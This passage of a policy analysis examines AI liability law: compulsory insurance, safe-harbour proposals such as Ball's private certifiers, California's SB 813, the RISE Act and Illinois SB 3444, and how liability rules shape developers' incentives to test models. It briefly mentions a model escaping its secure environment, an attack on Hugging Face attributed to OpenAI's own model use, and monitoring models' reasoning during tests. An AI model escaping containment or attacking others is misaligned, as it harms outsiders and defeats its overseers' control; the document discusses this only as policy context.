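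The government would have to know the risk to set the fee. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and reward their answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum. This method favours answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted, which is meant to make honesty the best strategy. Honest experts can still be badly wrong about something that has never happened. Confusing a 1% risk with a 0.1% risk would change the fee by more than a billion dollars.

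Another proposal, "shared residual liability", resembles the nuclear industry's pooled contributions. As Oxford Law Blogs describes it, frontier companies would jointly pay whatever the responsible company could not. The responsible company's own costs would stay the same, so any improvement in safety would have to come from its rivals. If the rivals were liable for the other $195 billion in Ramakrishnan's example, moving the developer from the basic to the comprehensive regime would take $190 million of extra safety spending and cut their expected bill by about $1.76 billion. They would save money even if they paid for the extra safety themselves. But they would need to inspect a competitor's unreleased models, and careful companies would have to help pay for disasters caused by reckless ones.

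### Would insurers police safety?

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer pays for harm has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by making the company pay part of the loss, charging it less if it is careful, inspecting it, or refusing to cover it.

The nuclear industry is the most encouraging example of insurers reducing risk. American Nuclear Insurers has engineers inspect plants regularly and adjusts premiums according to what they find. It has no competitor for the compulsory liability cover, so it keeps the savings when it prevents accidents. A separate mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures, requires its members to join the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout writes that the institute once got two senior executives dismissed by telling their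 company's board and the government regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. But the government also regulates nuclear plants strictly, so it is hard to know how much of their safety record is due to insurers.

Research on pollution suggests that the effect of insurance depends on the size of the risk. Insurance seems to reduce disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but companies insured against small, frequent pollution sometimes pollute more. Trout found that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million, and that mutuals and specialised insurers are best at preventing losses. Insurers also need stable law, because they can't price a liability that judges may redefine next year.

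Trout concluded in December 2025 that frontier developers' inability to pay for the harm they might cause was probably not the main reason they take too little care. He had argued the opposite in 2024. He now puts more weight on the race for market share and on overconfident founders. Each company pays for its own safety research while its competitors share the benefits, and the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents.

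That is only a hunch, but it suggests a different reason for compulsory insurance. Even a rich company would have to persuade a cautious outsider that its model was safe. The premium alone might not change the developer's behaviour much. In Ramakrishnan's example, with $20 billion of cover, moving from the basic to the comprehensive regime would cost the developer $190 million and save it only $180 million in premiums. An insurer would have much more influence if it refused to cover the basic regime at all.

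Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew a less hopeful lesson from cyber insurance in an August 2025 paper. According to Trout's account, insurers sometimes hire lawyers who keep damaging information from coming out, which reduces what their customers owe without making them any safer. Cyber insurers also struggle to learn from past losses because attackers keep changing their methods.

Trout answers that strict liability would make these tactics less useful, because hiding evidence of carelessness doesn't help a company that must pay anyway. This is a good but incomplete reply, because the insurer would still gain by hiding evidence that its customer's model caused the harm. Losses that depend on criminals, as in the open-weight case, would also be hard to reduce.

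Frontier AI has few companies, like nuclear power, but its technology changes fast and it faces determined attackers, as in cyber insurance. Legislation can copy the nuclear insurance market, but it can't stop the technology from changing. Insurers have coped reasonably well with risks they had anticipated, but the attacks of September 2001 and the long closures during the pandemic caught them unprepared. Trout replies that governments and markets didn't foresee those events either.

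Trout's preferred law would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual. It would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in such a market, though it did not fund the research.

### What insurers cover now

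The existing market offers little of this. Trout reports that brokers expect ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as a chatbot's false statements or copyright violations. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers could dispute the claims, although courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. By late 2025 some insurers had begun to cover AI risks explicitly, while others were excluding them. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If insurers adopt these widely, developers could lose cover for small accidents as well as large ones.

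Existing insurance covers almost no catastrophic harm. Policies nearly always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the total payment for a single mistake. If a policy pays up to $5 million per claim and a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the lawsuits count as one claim and the insurer pays at most $5 million.

A government could require developers to buy more insurance, but this works only if they would be liable for the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to California's advisers on frontier AI, who had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, so if the customer owes nothing for a harm, that harm doesn't raise the premium or give the insurer a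 reason to care about safety.

Compulsory cover also has a cost, which developers will try to pass on to their customers. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the added safety is worth. This concern applies most to ordinary injuries to users, who may already have health insurance, and less to strangers harmed in a catastrophe, who don't pay the developer's prices and whose own insurance might not cover the harm.

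In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests tying the insurance requirement to a licence. A regulator would estimate the most harm a model could do, and the developer could release it only after an insurer agreed to cover that amount. The developer would then have to convince an insurer with money at stake, rather than officials, that its model was safe. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which Weil was still recommending insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities.

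In today's market, developers of the most dangerous models usually couldn't buy enough insurance. Weil said in 2024 that policies topped out at around $10 billion, and even Trout's higher figure is far below the cost of a pandemic. A strict insurance requirement would therefore ban any model with even a remote chance of causing one, unless the developer had enough capital of its own or the government covered the rest. Insurers also tend to leave a market when a new risk could ruin them. They did so with nuclear power in the 1950s and terrorism after 2001, and returned only after governments intervened.

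## Safe harbours: protection in exchange for safety work

Congress limited nuclear operators' liability on condition that they bought insurance. Most proposed AI safe harbours would instead require safety work, such as publishing test results or passing an outside audit. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much safety work is enough. Under negligence, a jury decides this after the accident, while under strict liability the developer decides for itself.

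### The parts of a safe harbour

A statute that creates a safe harbour has to settle:

- the entry condition, meaning what the developer must do
- who certifies that the developer has done it
- which claims the protection blocks
- how strong the protection is
- what forfeits it

Immunity defeats a claim outright. A cap lets the claimant win but limits the damages. A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise.

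If a claimant has lost $50 million and has a 40% chance of winning a negligence suit, the developer expects to pay $20 million. Immunity reduces that to zero, and a $10 million cap on damages reduces it to $4 million. A presumption of reasonable care may hardly change it, because a negligence claimant already has to prove carelessness. The presumption matters mainly if the claimant would have relied on an inference, such as the one in Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, or if the statute requires unusually strong evidence to rebut it. Against a strict liability claim, the presumption does not help the developer unless the statute also makes reasonable care a defence.

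### Ball's private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, which must be technically competent and independent of the industry. Each publishes its own safety and security standards and audits its clients once a year. Developers may join one of these bodies or none. If a developer joins and meets the standards, nobody can sue it in tort for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.

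This immunity does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example is an internal deployment in which the model escapes its secure environment and commits torts against outsiders. The immunity also does not block claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes. A developer loses the immunity if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and its certifier can withdraw the protection if the developer breaks the standards.

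Ball also describes weaker versions. Full immunity might apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above it, developers might get a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, the law might offer only a presumption of reasonable care for every claim, though Ball expects that some developers would then not join. He also notes that a dollar threshold would require a neutral third party to estimate the damage first, because courts normally do this during the litigation he wants to avoid.

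The certifiers would set standards for the whole company rather than for each model, because developers change their models almost weekly. Those standards could therefore cover internal tests, even though the immunity does not.

### California's SB 813

An early version of California's SB 813 closely resembled Ball's scheme. In March 2025 the bill offered civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee's summary does not limit the immunity to misuse, so the immunity may have been broader than Ball's. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* calls the protection an affirmative defence, which the developer has to raise and prove, and reports that each private body's designation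 would have lasted three years.

By May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). In January 2026 senators replaced the attorney general's role with a new state commission. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his framework.

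The Assembly passed the final version of SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan's *CA SB813*), and the governor approved it on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). Under the law, California will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. The goal, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, is an independent way to evaluate whether safeguards work as intended. That goal doesn't require protecting developers from suits. Even without a presumption, a developer could show a jury a favourable assessment as evidence of reasonable care, and a claimant could use an unfavourable one.

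### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Congress. The bill concerns errors by AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use to serve clients.

The bill requires the developer to publish two documents before deployment. The model card describes the training data, tests, performance and limitations, and the model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including the system prompt. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures. In return, the developer is immune from civil suits over errors, unless it was reckless or committed wilful misconduct. The bill appoints no certifier,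 so a court would check these conditions only after somebody sued.

The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its product misreads certain scans, and publishes nothing. It is still immune if a patient is harmed on 20 March, but it loses its immunity if the harm occurs on 5 April and the missing update caused it. If the radiologist would have ignored the warning anyway, the missing update didn't cause the harm and the developer keeps its immunity.

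The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. This standard rises if the industry improves, but companies can meet it with thin model cards if all their peers publish thin ones too. Judge Hand's court refused to let tugboat owners set their own standard this way.

The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) denies that the bill gives AI "blanket immunity" and says that professionals remain responsible for their advice. But if a model misstates a dose and a careful doctor would not have noticed the error, the doctor is not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee, and like the AI LEAD Act it will lapse with the current Congress.

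### The Illinois shield bill

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release.

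These thresholds are nearly the same as the ARCH Act's but have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the hundredth death raises the developer's expected liability from $396 million to $1 billion under the ARCH Act, whereas under SB 3444 it would have reduced that liability to zero.

The harm also had to come from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. The developer would therefore have had immunity if its model helped somebody build a biological weapon, but not if a criminal used the model to plan a conventional cyberattack that shut down a hospital network, and directed the attack himself.

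The conditions for protection were weak. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, with no minimum standard for the tests. It had to cover "whether and how" outsiders would assess the model, so a developer could comply by stating that none would. The developer had to follow the protocol only before release, so ignoring it afterwards would not have forfeited the protection unless the developer was reckless. A developer could also skip the publication requirements if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

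OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). But in May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the bill's safe harbour (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). The bill returned to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, and the Illinois General Assembly's status page lists no vote (*SB3444*, 2026).

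Illinois enacted a different law in July 2026, and both companies endorsed it, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. It requires annual outside audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The audits start in 2028, and only the state can enforce the law (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The Illinois law weakens the argument that a state has to offer immunity to get developers to accept audits.

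### Preemption

Congress can also protect developers by preempting state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. It would also require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and they could face fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

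Unlike a safe harbour, preemption protects developers even if they haven't earned it. A company that broke the federal rules might be fined, but the state laws would still not apply to it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn minimum standards into maximum ones.

A claim for ordinary negligence would probably survive, because it rests on a general rule rather than one written for AI. But a developer could argue that a verdict about how it trained its model regulates development. Ball's 2025 draft federal statute avoids this dispute by preserving state laws of general applicability, which it defines to include the common law. The draft offers no immunity, and Ball writes in its findings that tort law is better suited to AI than static regulation or licensing. That view is hard to reconcile with his private certification scheme, which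 rests partly on the claim that tort law is ill-suited to frontier development.

| | Entry condition | Who checks | Claims blocked | Protection | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's scheme | Meeting a private body's standards | A licensed private body, every year | Tort claims over other people's misuse | Immunity, or a weaker variant | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence; loss of certification |
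| SB 813 (2025 versions) | Certification of the model | A private body designated by the attorney general | Claims over harm from the model | Immunity in March, a presumption by May | Loss of certification |
| RISE Act | Publishing a model card, specification and documentation | The court, after a suit | Claims over errors in professional use | Immunity | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm |
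| SB 3444 | Publishing a safety protocol and report | Usually the court, after a suit | Claims over critical harms | Immunity | Intent or recklessness; breaking the protocol before release |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | None | Nobody | State laws specific to model development | Displacement for three years | Nothing |

SB 3444 also allowed a developer with a similar protocol to qualify for the safe harbour by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for AI models or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

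### The administration's refusal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability exemption for AI labs in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026. He said that the labs were asking for one and that Congress should not give them "a blank check on liability" (Bracken (2026), in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later he told CNBC that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

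Bessent seems to have overstated the request. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay calling for slower AI development and asking the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and a waiver for their discussions would address that risk without affecting the claims of anyone injured by a model. OpenAI's earlier support for SB 3444 is a better example of what Bessent was warning against.

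Eastland reports that on 9 October the president's AI task force also told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. It later urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This is a much smaller concession than immunity from victims' suits.

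Refusing a waiver preserves only the liability that already exists. For purely financial losses, such as most of Hugging Face's, there may be none.

### What earlier safe harbours did

After the attacks of September 2001, companies feared ruinous lawsuits if security technology they sold failed to stop another attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security approve such technology and services. An approved seller's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry. A higher level of approval gives the seller a presumption of immunity, which a claimant can overcome only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the application. The department has approved hundreds of products and services.

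The Act's best-known dispute followed the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, in which a gunman firing from a hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed 60 people. MGM's security contractor had the higher approval. In 2018, MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, seeking a ruling that the Act protected it too, and then agreed to settle their claims for $800 million. No court decided whether MGM was right, so sixteen years after Congress passed the Act, a company with a plausible claim to its protection still couldn't know whether it applied.

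Under an Ohio law in force since November 2018, a company sued in tort over a data breach can defend itself by proving that its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. No outside body certifies the programme. When the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version, so the standard stays fairly current without legislators having to rewrite it.

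The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protects companies that supply raw materials and parts for medical implants. A supplier can get out of a suit early if it did not make or sell the implant and its material met the contract's specifications. Congress passed the Act after the failure of jaw implants that a small company, Vitek, had made with DuPont's Teflon. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which won but spent more than $40 million over ten years of litigation. Large suppliers then withdrew from the implant market. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* that patenting of implants fell by 36% relative to other medical technologies, while suppliers' patenting of the materials did not change significantly.

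This is good evidence that liability can suppress useful products made by other companies, though the evidence of damage before the Act is clearer than the evidence that the Act succeeded. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because DuPont supplied a general-purpose material and had little to do with the implant's design, while a frontier developer shapes how its model behaves in a customer's product and usually knows most about the model's dangers.

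American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed the decline largely on liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against the makers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. Deliveries recovered to about 2,800 in 2000, though a strong economy probably helped.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to study safety and found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its maker was exempt. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. But the makers had designed these planes many years earlier, so the study shows how the exemption affected the people flying them, not the design of new planes.

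The result partly supports the RISE Act, because a lawyer who can't blame the developer has more reason to check a model's citations. It doesn't support removing developers' liability to third parties, who can do nothing to make a model safer.

### Certainty, rewards and other people's crimes

Ball argues that tort law is too unpredictable to govern frontier development. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they set no precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. The first important rule for frontier AI might come from one unusual case before a judge with no expertise. Ball says uncertainty about liability caused an insurance crisis in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day-care centres and towns struggled to buy cover. Hyperdimensional adds that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media all have some protection from lawsuits.

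A second attraction is that a safe harbour rewards verified work. Under negligence, outside testing is only evidence of care, whereas Ball's certification would give the developer more definite legal protection. It might also help the developer win corporate customers, which he thinks could matter more to it than a fine. But the legal protection can't be worth more than the liability it removes, so it gives a nearly judgment-proof developer little reason to seek certification.

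Ball's main argument is that AI developers shouldn't be liable for every crime people commit with AI. If someone uses a telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the telephone company, or the power company that supplied electricity to the thief's computer. AI has at least as many uses, so Ball argues that making its developers pay for all misuse would be like charging them for the harms of civilisation. Ball imagines that people have no more intelligence than apes until someone finds a spring whose water makes them as clever as we are. If the seller of the water were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody would sell it.

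The spring example is a good argument against strict liability for misuse, but a much weaker one against negligence, which would make the seller pay only for harm that her own carelessness caused. She might be liable for selling a barrel to someone who had just announced a plan to poison the village, but not for every later murder. Telephone and power companies also operate under extensive regulation, as Ball accepts, and they don't supply the criminal with a plan.

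Ball also worries that victims will sue the richest company instead of the most blameworthy one. He cites Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm. Courts can partly address this concern by dividing damages according to fault, which would protect Anthropic without protecting a careless developer.

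He overstates the case in arguing that any liability regime would in effect be strict for open models because a developer can always make a closed model safer than an open one. A court applying negligence can also weigh the benefits to researchers and defenders that would be lost if the model were closed.

### Ageing standards, lenient certifiers and unpaid victims

Safe harbour conditions can become outdated if they are fixed in statute. If a statute lists three tests, developers will run those tests even after researchers have found better ones, and courts will still have to protect the developers who run them. Ball proposes leaving the standards to competing private bodies, which can revise them faster than a legislature can. But annual audits may also be too slow. He estimates that a capability available only at high cost today will be about ten times cheaper within a year, so far more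 people may be able to afford to misuse it by the next audit.

Competition among certifiers creates a second problem, because a developer can choose the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies, which depended on fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2008. Ball proposes that if the commission finds a certifier negligent, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and all of the certifier's clients would then lose their immunity.

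Suppose immunity is worth $100 million a year to a developer and a lenient certifier saves it $5 million of safety work. Each of the certifier's clients has a 2% chance per year of causing a scandal that costs the certifier its licence and the clients a year of immunity. If the certifier has *n* clients, the chance of losing its licence is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

With five clients the chance is about 9.6%, so each developer expects to lose $9.6 million to save $5 million and should go elsewhere. With one client the chance is 2%, and the expected loss of $2 million is less than the saving. The penalty discourages developers from sharing a lax certifier, but not from using one that serves a single company. Frontier AI has so few developers that a certifier could easily have only one client. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a large certifier's licence if that would expose half the industry to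 lawsuits.

Ball suggests that certifiers' staff should sell any shares in AI companies, and that people who recently worked in the industry should not sit on certifiers' boards. These rules would help with personal conflicts of interest, but not with a certifier's incentive to keep its clients. His scheme draws on an earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for competing private regulators. Clark's company, Anthropic, would be among the companies choosing a regulator.

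The most serious objection is that immunity leaves victims uncompensated. A reader replying to Hyperdimensional points out that somebody always bears the loss. If a careless developer is immune, the loss falls on a bystander who did nothing wrong and could not have made the model safer. The reader also rejects Ball's suggestion that contracts could replace much of tort law, because a bystander has no contract with the developer.

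Ball might answer that courts are an expensive way to help victims. He reports that victims receive about 50% of the money awarded in tort litigation, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine compensation programme. But the vaccine programme pays from a fund, which Congress finances with a tax on vaccines. Ball's figures support adding a fund to his own scheme, which has none and would leave victims of misuse with nothing from a certified developer.

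A cap or presumption would also do less damage than immunity. Under a cap, victims recover something, and under a presumption they can still recover everything if they prove that the certifier missed serious carelessness. Developers would find either less attractive than immunity, and Ball is probably right that some would choose not to take part. Illinois's audit law avoids this problem by making audits mandatory.

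### The three cases under Ball's design

Hugging Face could still sue, because the attack came from OpenAI's own use of its model, which Ball expressly excludes from the immunity. Certification would not improve Hugging Face's claim for economic loss, but it might have made the attack less likely. A certifier could have required OpenAI to monitor models' reasoning during dangerous tests. But a yearly audit might have missed the warnings between late May and July. If the certifier later found that OpenAI broke its standards by ignoring those warnings, it could withdraw OpenAI's protection against unrelated claims over misuse. The risk of losing that protection gives OpenAI an indirect reason to run its tests carefully.

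The Raine case depends on what counts as misuse, which Ball's outline does not define. OpenAI says Adam broke its terms of use. If breaking the terms counts as misuse, a developer can widen its own immunity by writing stricter terms, and a rule against discussing self-harm would protect it in the conversations where a safe design matters most. The family would answer that Ball's argument concerns customers who harm third parties, and that their complaint is about how the chatbot behaved. Their reading is better, but a legislature should write it into the statute by limiting misuse to crimes and intentional wrongs against other people.

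The open-weight attack is the kind of case Ball has in mind. A certifier might have special standards for open models, and a developer that met them would owe the victims nothing unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The criminal can't pay, so the victims would bear $7 billion of losses. Under the variant with a $500 million threshold, the developer would lose its immunity because the attack caused $5 billion of damage. Either ordinary negligence law or a presumption of reasonable care would then apply, and the victims' burden of proof would be much the same under either.

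A developer that had hardly tested its model should not have obtained certification, so the immunity would not protect it. One that had tested thoroughly might well have won a negligence suit anyway. The immunity changes the result mainly for a developer between these extremes, which satisfied its certifier but would not have satisfied a jury. Whether that developer deserves protection depends on whether the certifier or the jury is the better judge of reasonable care. A specialist certifier knows more about models than a jury does, but it has an incentive to be lenient because it wants the developer to hire it again.

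## How each rule changes the incentive to test

A certification scheme can make testing a condition of protection from liability. Without one, a developer decides how hard to look for dangers in its model, and it may prefer not to know. Tests cost money and can delay a release, and a bad result can help a future claimant. The liability rule determines how much this last worry matters.

### When finding out is worth the money

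The basic theory comes from Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as is best for society, while under negligence the result depends on exactly how courts define the rule.

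Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a hidden hazard, which, if present, has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A $2 million test reveals whether the hazard is present, and a $30 million fix halves the risk.

Without a test, the expected harm is $20 million. Fixing the model blindly would be a waste, because it would cost $30 million and prevent only $10 million of expected harm. A developer that tests pays for the fix only when the hazard is there. In millions of dollars, the total cost to society is then

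2 + 0.2 × (30 + 50) = 18

where 50 is the expected harm that remains after the fix. Testing therefore leaves society $2 million better off.

If victims can always prove their case, a strictly liable developer bears the same costs as society, so it tests. But suppose the victims of an untested model have only a probability *r* of proving that it caused their harm, and that test records showing the hazard would make proof certain. The developer then expects to pay 20*r* without a test and 18 with one, so it tests only if *r* is above 0.9.

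Wendy Wagner (1997) makes essentially this objection to Shavell in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. She argues that his conclusion about strict liability wrongly assumes that victims can get the evidence they need from someone other than the manufacturer.

Test records discourage testing, but the larger problem is that a company that will often avoid paying for harm has too little reason to look for it. If the records made no difference to proof, the developer would expect to pay 8 + 10*r* with a test, and it would still test only if *r* were above 0.8.

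### What the developer knew, and what it should have known

Under negligence, testing can protect the developer. Suppose a developer that tests, and fixes any hazard it finds, always counts as careful. It pays $2 million for the test and an average of $6 million for the fix, and owes nothing for the remaining harm. If a jury would find an untested developer careless with probability *b*, the developer tests when

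8 < 20*rb*

or when *r* times *b* is above 0.4. This is a much easier condition to meet than the one under strict liability, unless juries seldom blame developers for failing to test. If *r* is 1 and *b* is 0.3, strict liability produces the test and negligence doesn't.

The incentive to test depends heavily on whether the court judges a developer by what it knew or by what it should have known. A developer that hasn't tested knows only that there is a 20% chance of a hazard, which isn't enough to justify the $30 million fix. If the court considers only what the developer knew, it was careful and owes nothing. Testing would cost it $8 million and gain it nothing. Even if the test were free, testing would cost the developer $6 million on average, because it would have to pay for the fix whenever it found the hazard. Wagner quotes Shavell's conclusion that under such a rule a company may refuse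 to obtain information "no matter how cheaply it can be done".

American courts usually judge negligence by what a reasonable developer would have known, which avoids the worst of this. Companies may also learn too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report Louis Kaplow and Shavell's argument that negligence can encourage this, because a company that meets the standard of care escapes all liability. If the test in the example cost $10 million, it would raise the total cost to society from $20 million to $26 million. But if *r* and *b* were both 1, the developer would still run the test, because its own cost would fall from $20 million to $16 million. A court that applied Learned Hand's inequality properly would excuse a developer for skipping such an expensive test, but a jury that has just heard about a disaster might not.

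The following table compares the rules. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without a test | Developer's expected cost with a test | When it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 20*r* | 18 | *r* > 0.9 |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer should have known | 20*rb* | 8 | *rb* > 0.4 |
| Negligence, judged only by what it knew | 0 | 8 | Never |
| Strict liability, with a safe harbour for testing alone | 20*r* | 2 | *r* > 0.1, but it doesn't fix the hazard |
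| Strict liability, with a safe harbour for testing and fixing | 20*r* | 8 | *r* > 0.4 |

Product liability is closer to strict liability under the consumer-expectations test and closer to negligence under the risk-utility test. The AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill both make testing part of deciding whether a product is defective, which in effect raises *b*. The European presumptions of causation raise *r*, and the EU's state-of-the-art defence doesn't excuse a developer for a hazard that available tests would have found. The ARCH Act imposes strict liability but doesn't change *r*.

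### Safe harbours that stop at the test

Under a safe harbour that requires only testing, the developer spends $2 million on tests, finds the hazard if it exists, and has no financial reason to fix it. The total cost to society is $22 million, more than if nobody had tested. If the safe harbour also requires the fix, the cost falls to $18 million.

Most proposals for AI avoid the extreme version because they deny protection to reckless developers. A company that discovered a 10% chance of a billion-dollar disaster and released the model anyway would probably count as reckless. For a hazard that serious, the exception works almost like a duty to fix it. The exception has much less effect when findings are smaller or more ambiguous, because releasing a model with a modest known flaw is rarely reckless.

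In the example, the better safe harbour has the same threshold as negligence, so it adds nothing if courts apply negligence perfectly. It becomes useful if they sometimes hold careful developers liable. If a developer that tested and fixed its model still had a 20% chance of losing in court, it would expect to pay another $2 million and would test only if *rb* exceeded 0.5. Certification could remove that risk, but victims of the remaining harm would then get no compensation.

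### How fragile the numbers are

The threshold is higher under strict liability than under negligence because a strictly liable developer pays for the harm that remains after the fix, while a careful developer under negligence doesn't. If the fix removed 90% of the risk instead of half, the threshold under strict liability would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, while the threshold under negligence would stay at 0.4. Strict liability therefore discourages testing most when the developer can do little to reduce the risks it finds.

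Punitive damages further weaken the incentive to test. Suppose juries awarded 20% more for the remaining harm after seeing records that the developer knew of the hazard. Testing would then cost the developer $20 million, and even with perfect proof the developer would gain nothing by learning of the hazard.

The example overstates the incentive to test under negligence. Its fix removes exactly half the risk, so a claimant with only those statistics can't prove causation under the ordinary rule. That makes *r* zero, and the developer doesn't test. The 0.4 threshold matters only if the court relaxes proof of causation, as in *Zuchowicz*, or if the claimant has better evidence about her own case.

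A developer without enough assets also has less reason to test. Even with perfect proof, a strictly liable developer worth less than $800 million would skip the test. Under negligence, with *b* also equal to 1, the threshold is $400 million.

Insurance can discourage testing even if the insurer prices the risk correctly. With perfect proof under strict liability, an untested developer could buy full cover for a $20 million premium. A tested developer would pay $2 million in total if the model turned out safe and $82 million if it didn't, including the fix and a higher premium. Testing has a lower average cost, at $18 million, but a cautious company might prefer the certain $20 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the danger of learning that one is a bad risk "classification risk", and show that it can make a company worse off for obtaining information. This probably matters more to a start-up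 than to a large developer, since, as Trout notes, economists usually treat companies as indifferent to such risk. An insurer could also refuse to cover an untested model.

### The evidence from toxic products

Wagner's article is about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects years after exposure. A claimant has to produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause her type of illness. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, but if it does none, the claimant may have nothing to cite. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". She also describes a "penalty for knowledge", because a manufacturer that tests may create the evidence that claimants lack. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose research was state of the art, but others don't, and claimants often choose where to sue. A company that tests almost well enough may therefore lose the defence and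 have its own studies used against it.

In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated that about 80% of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce had no toxicity data at all. Chemicals made in large quantities were no better studied than rarer ones. Cost can't fully explain the missing data, because a basic screening needed only one or two tests, and some screening tests that the chemical industry was resisting in the 1990s cost $200,000 to $328,000 per chemical.

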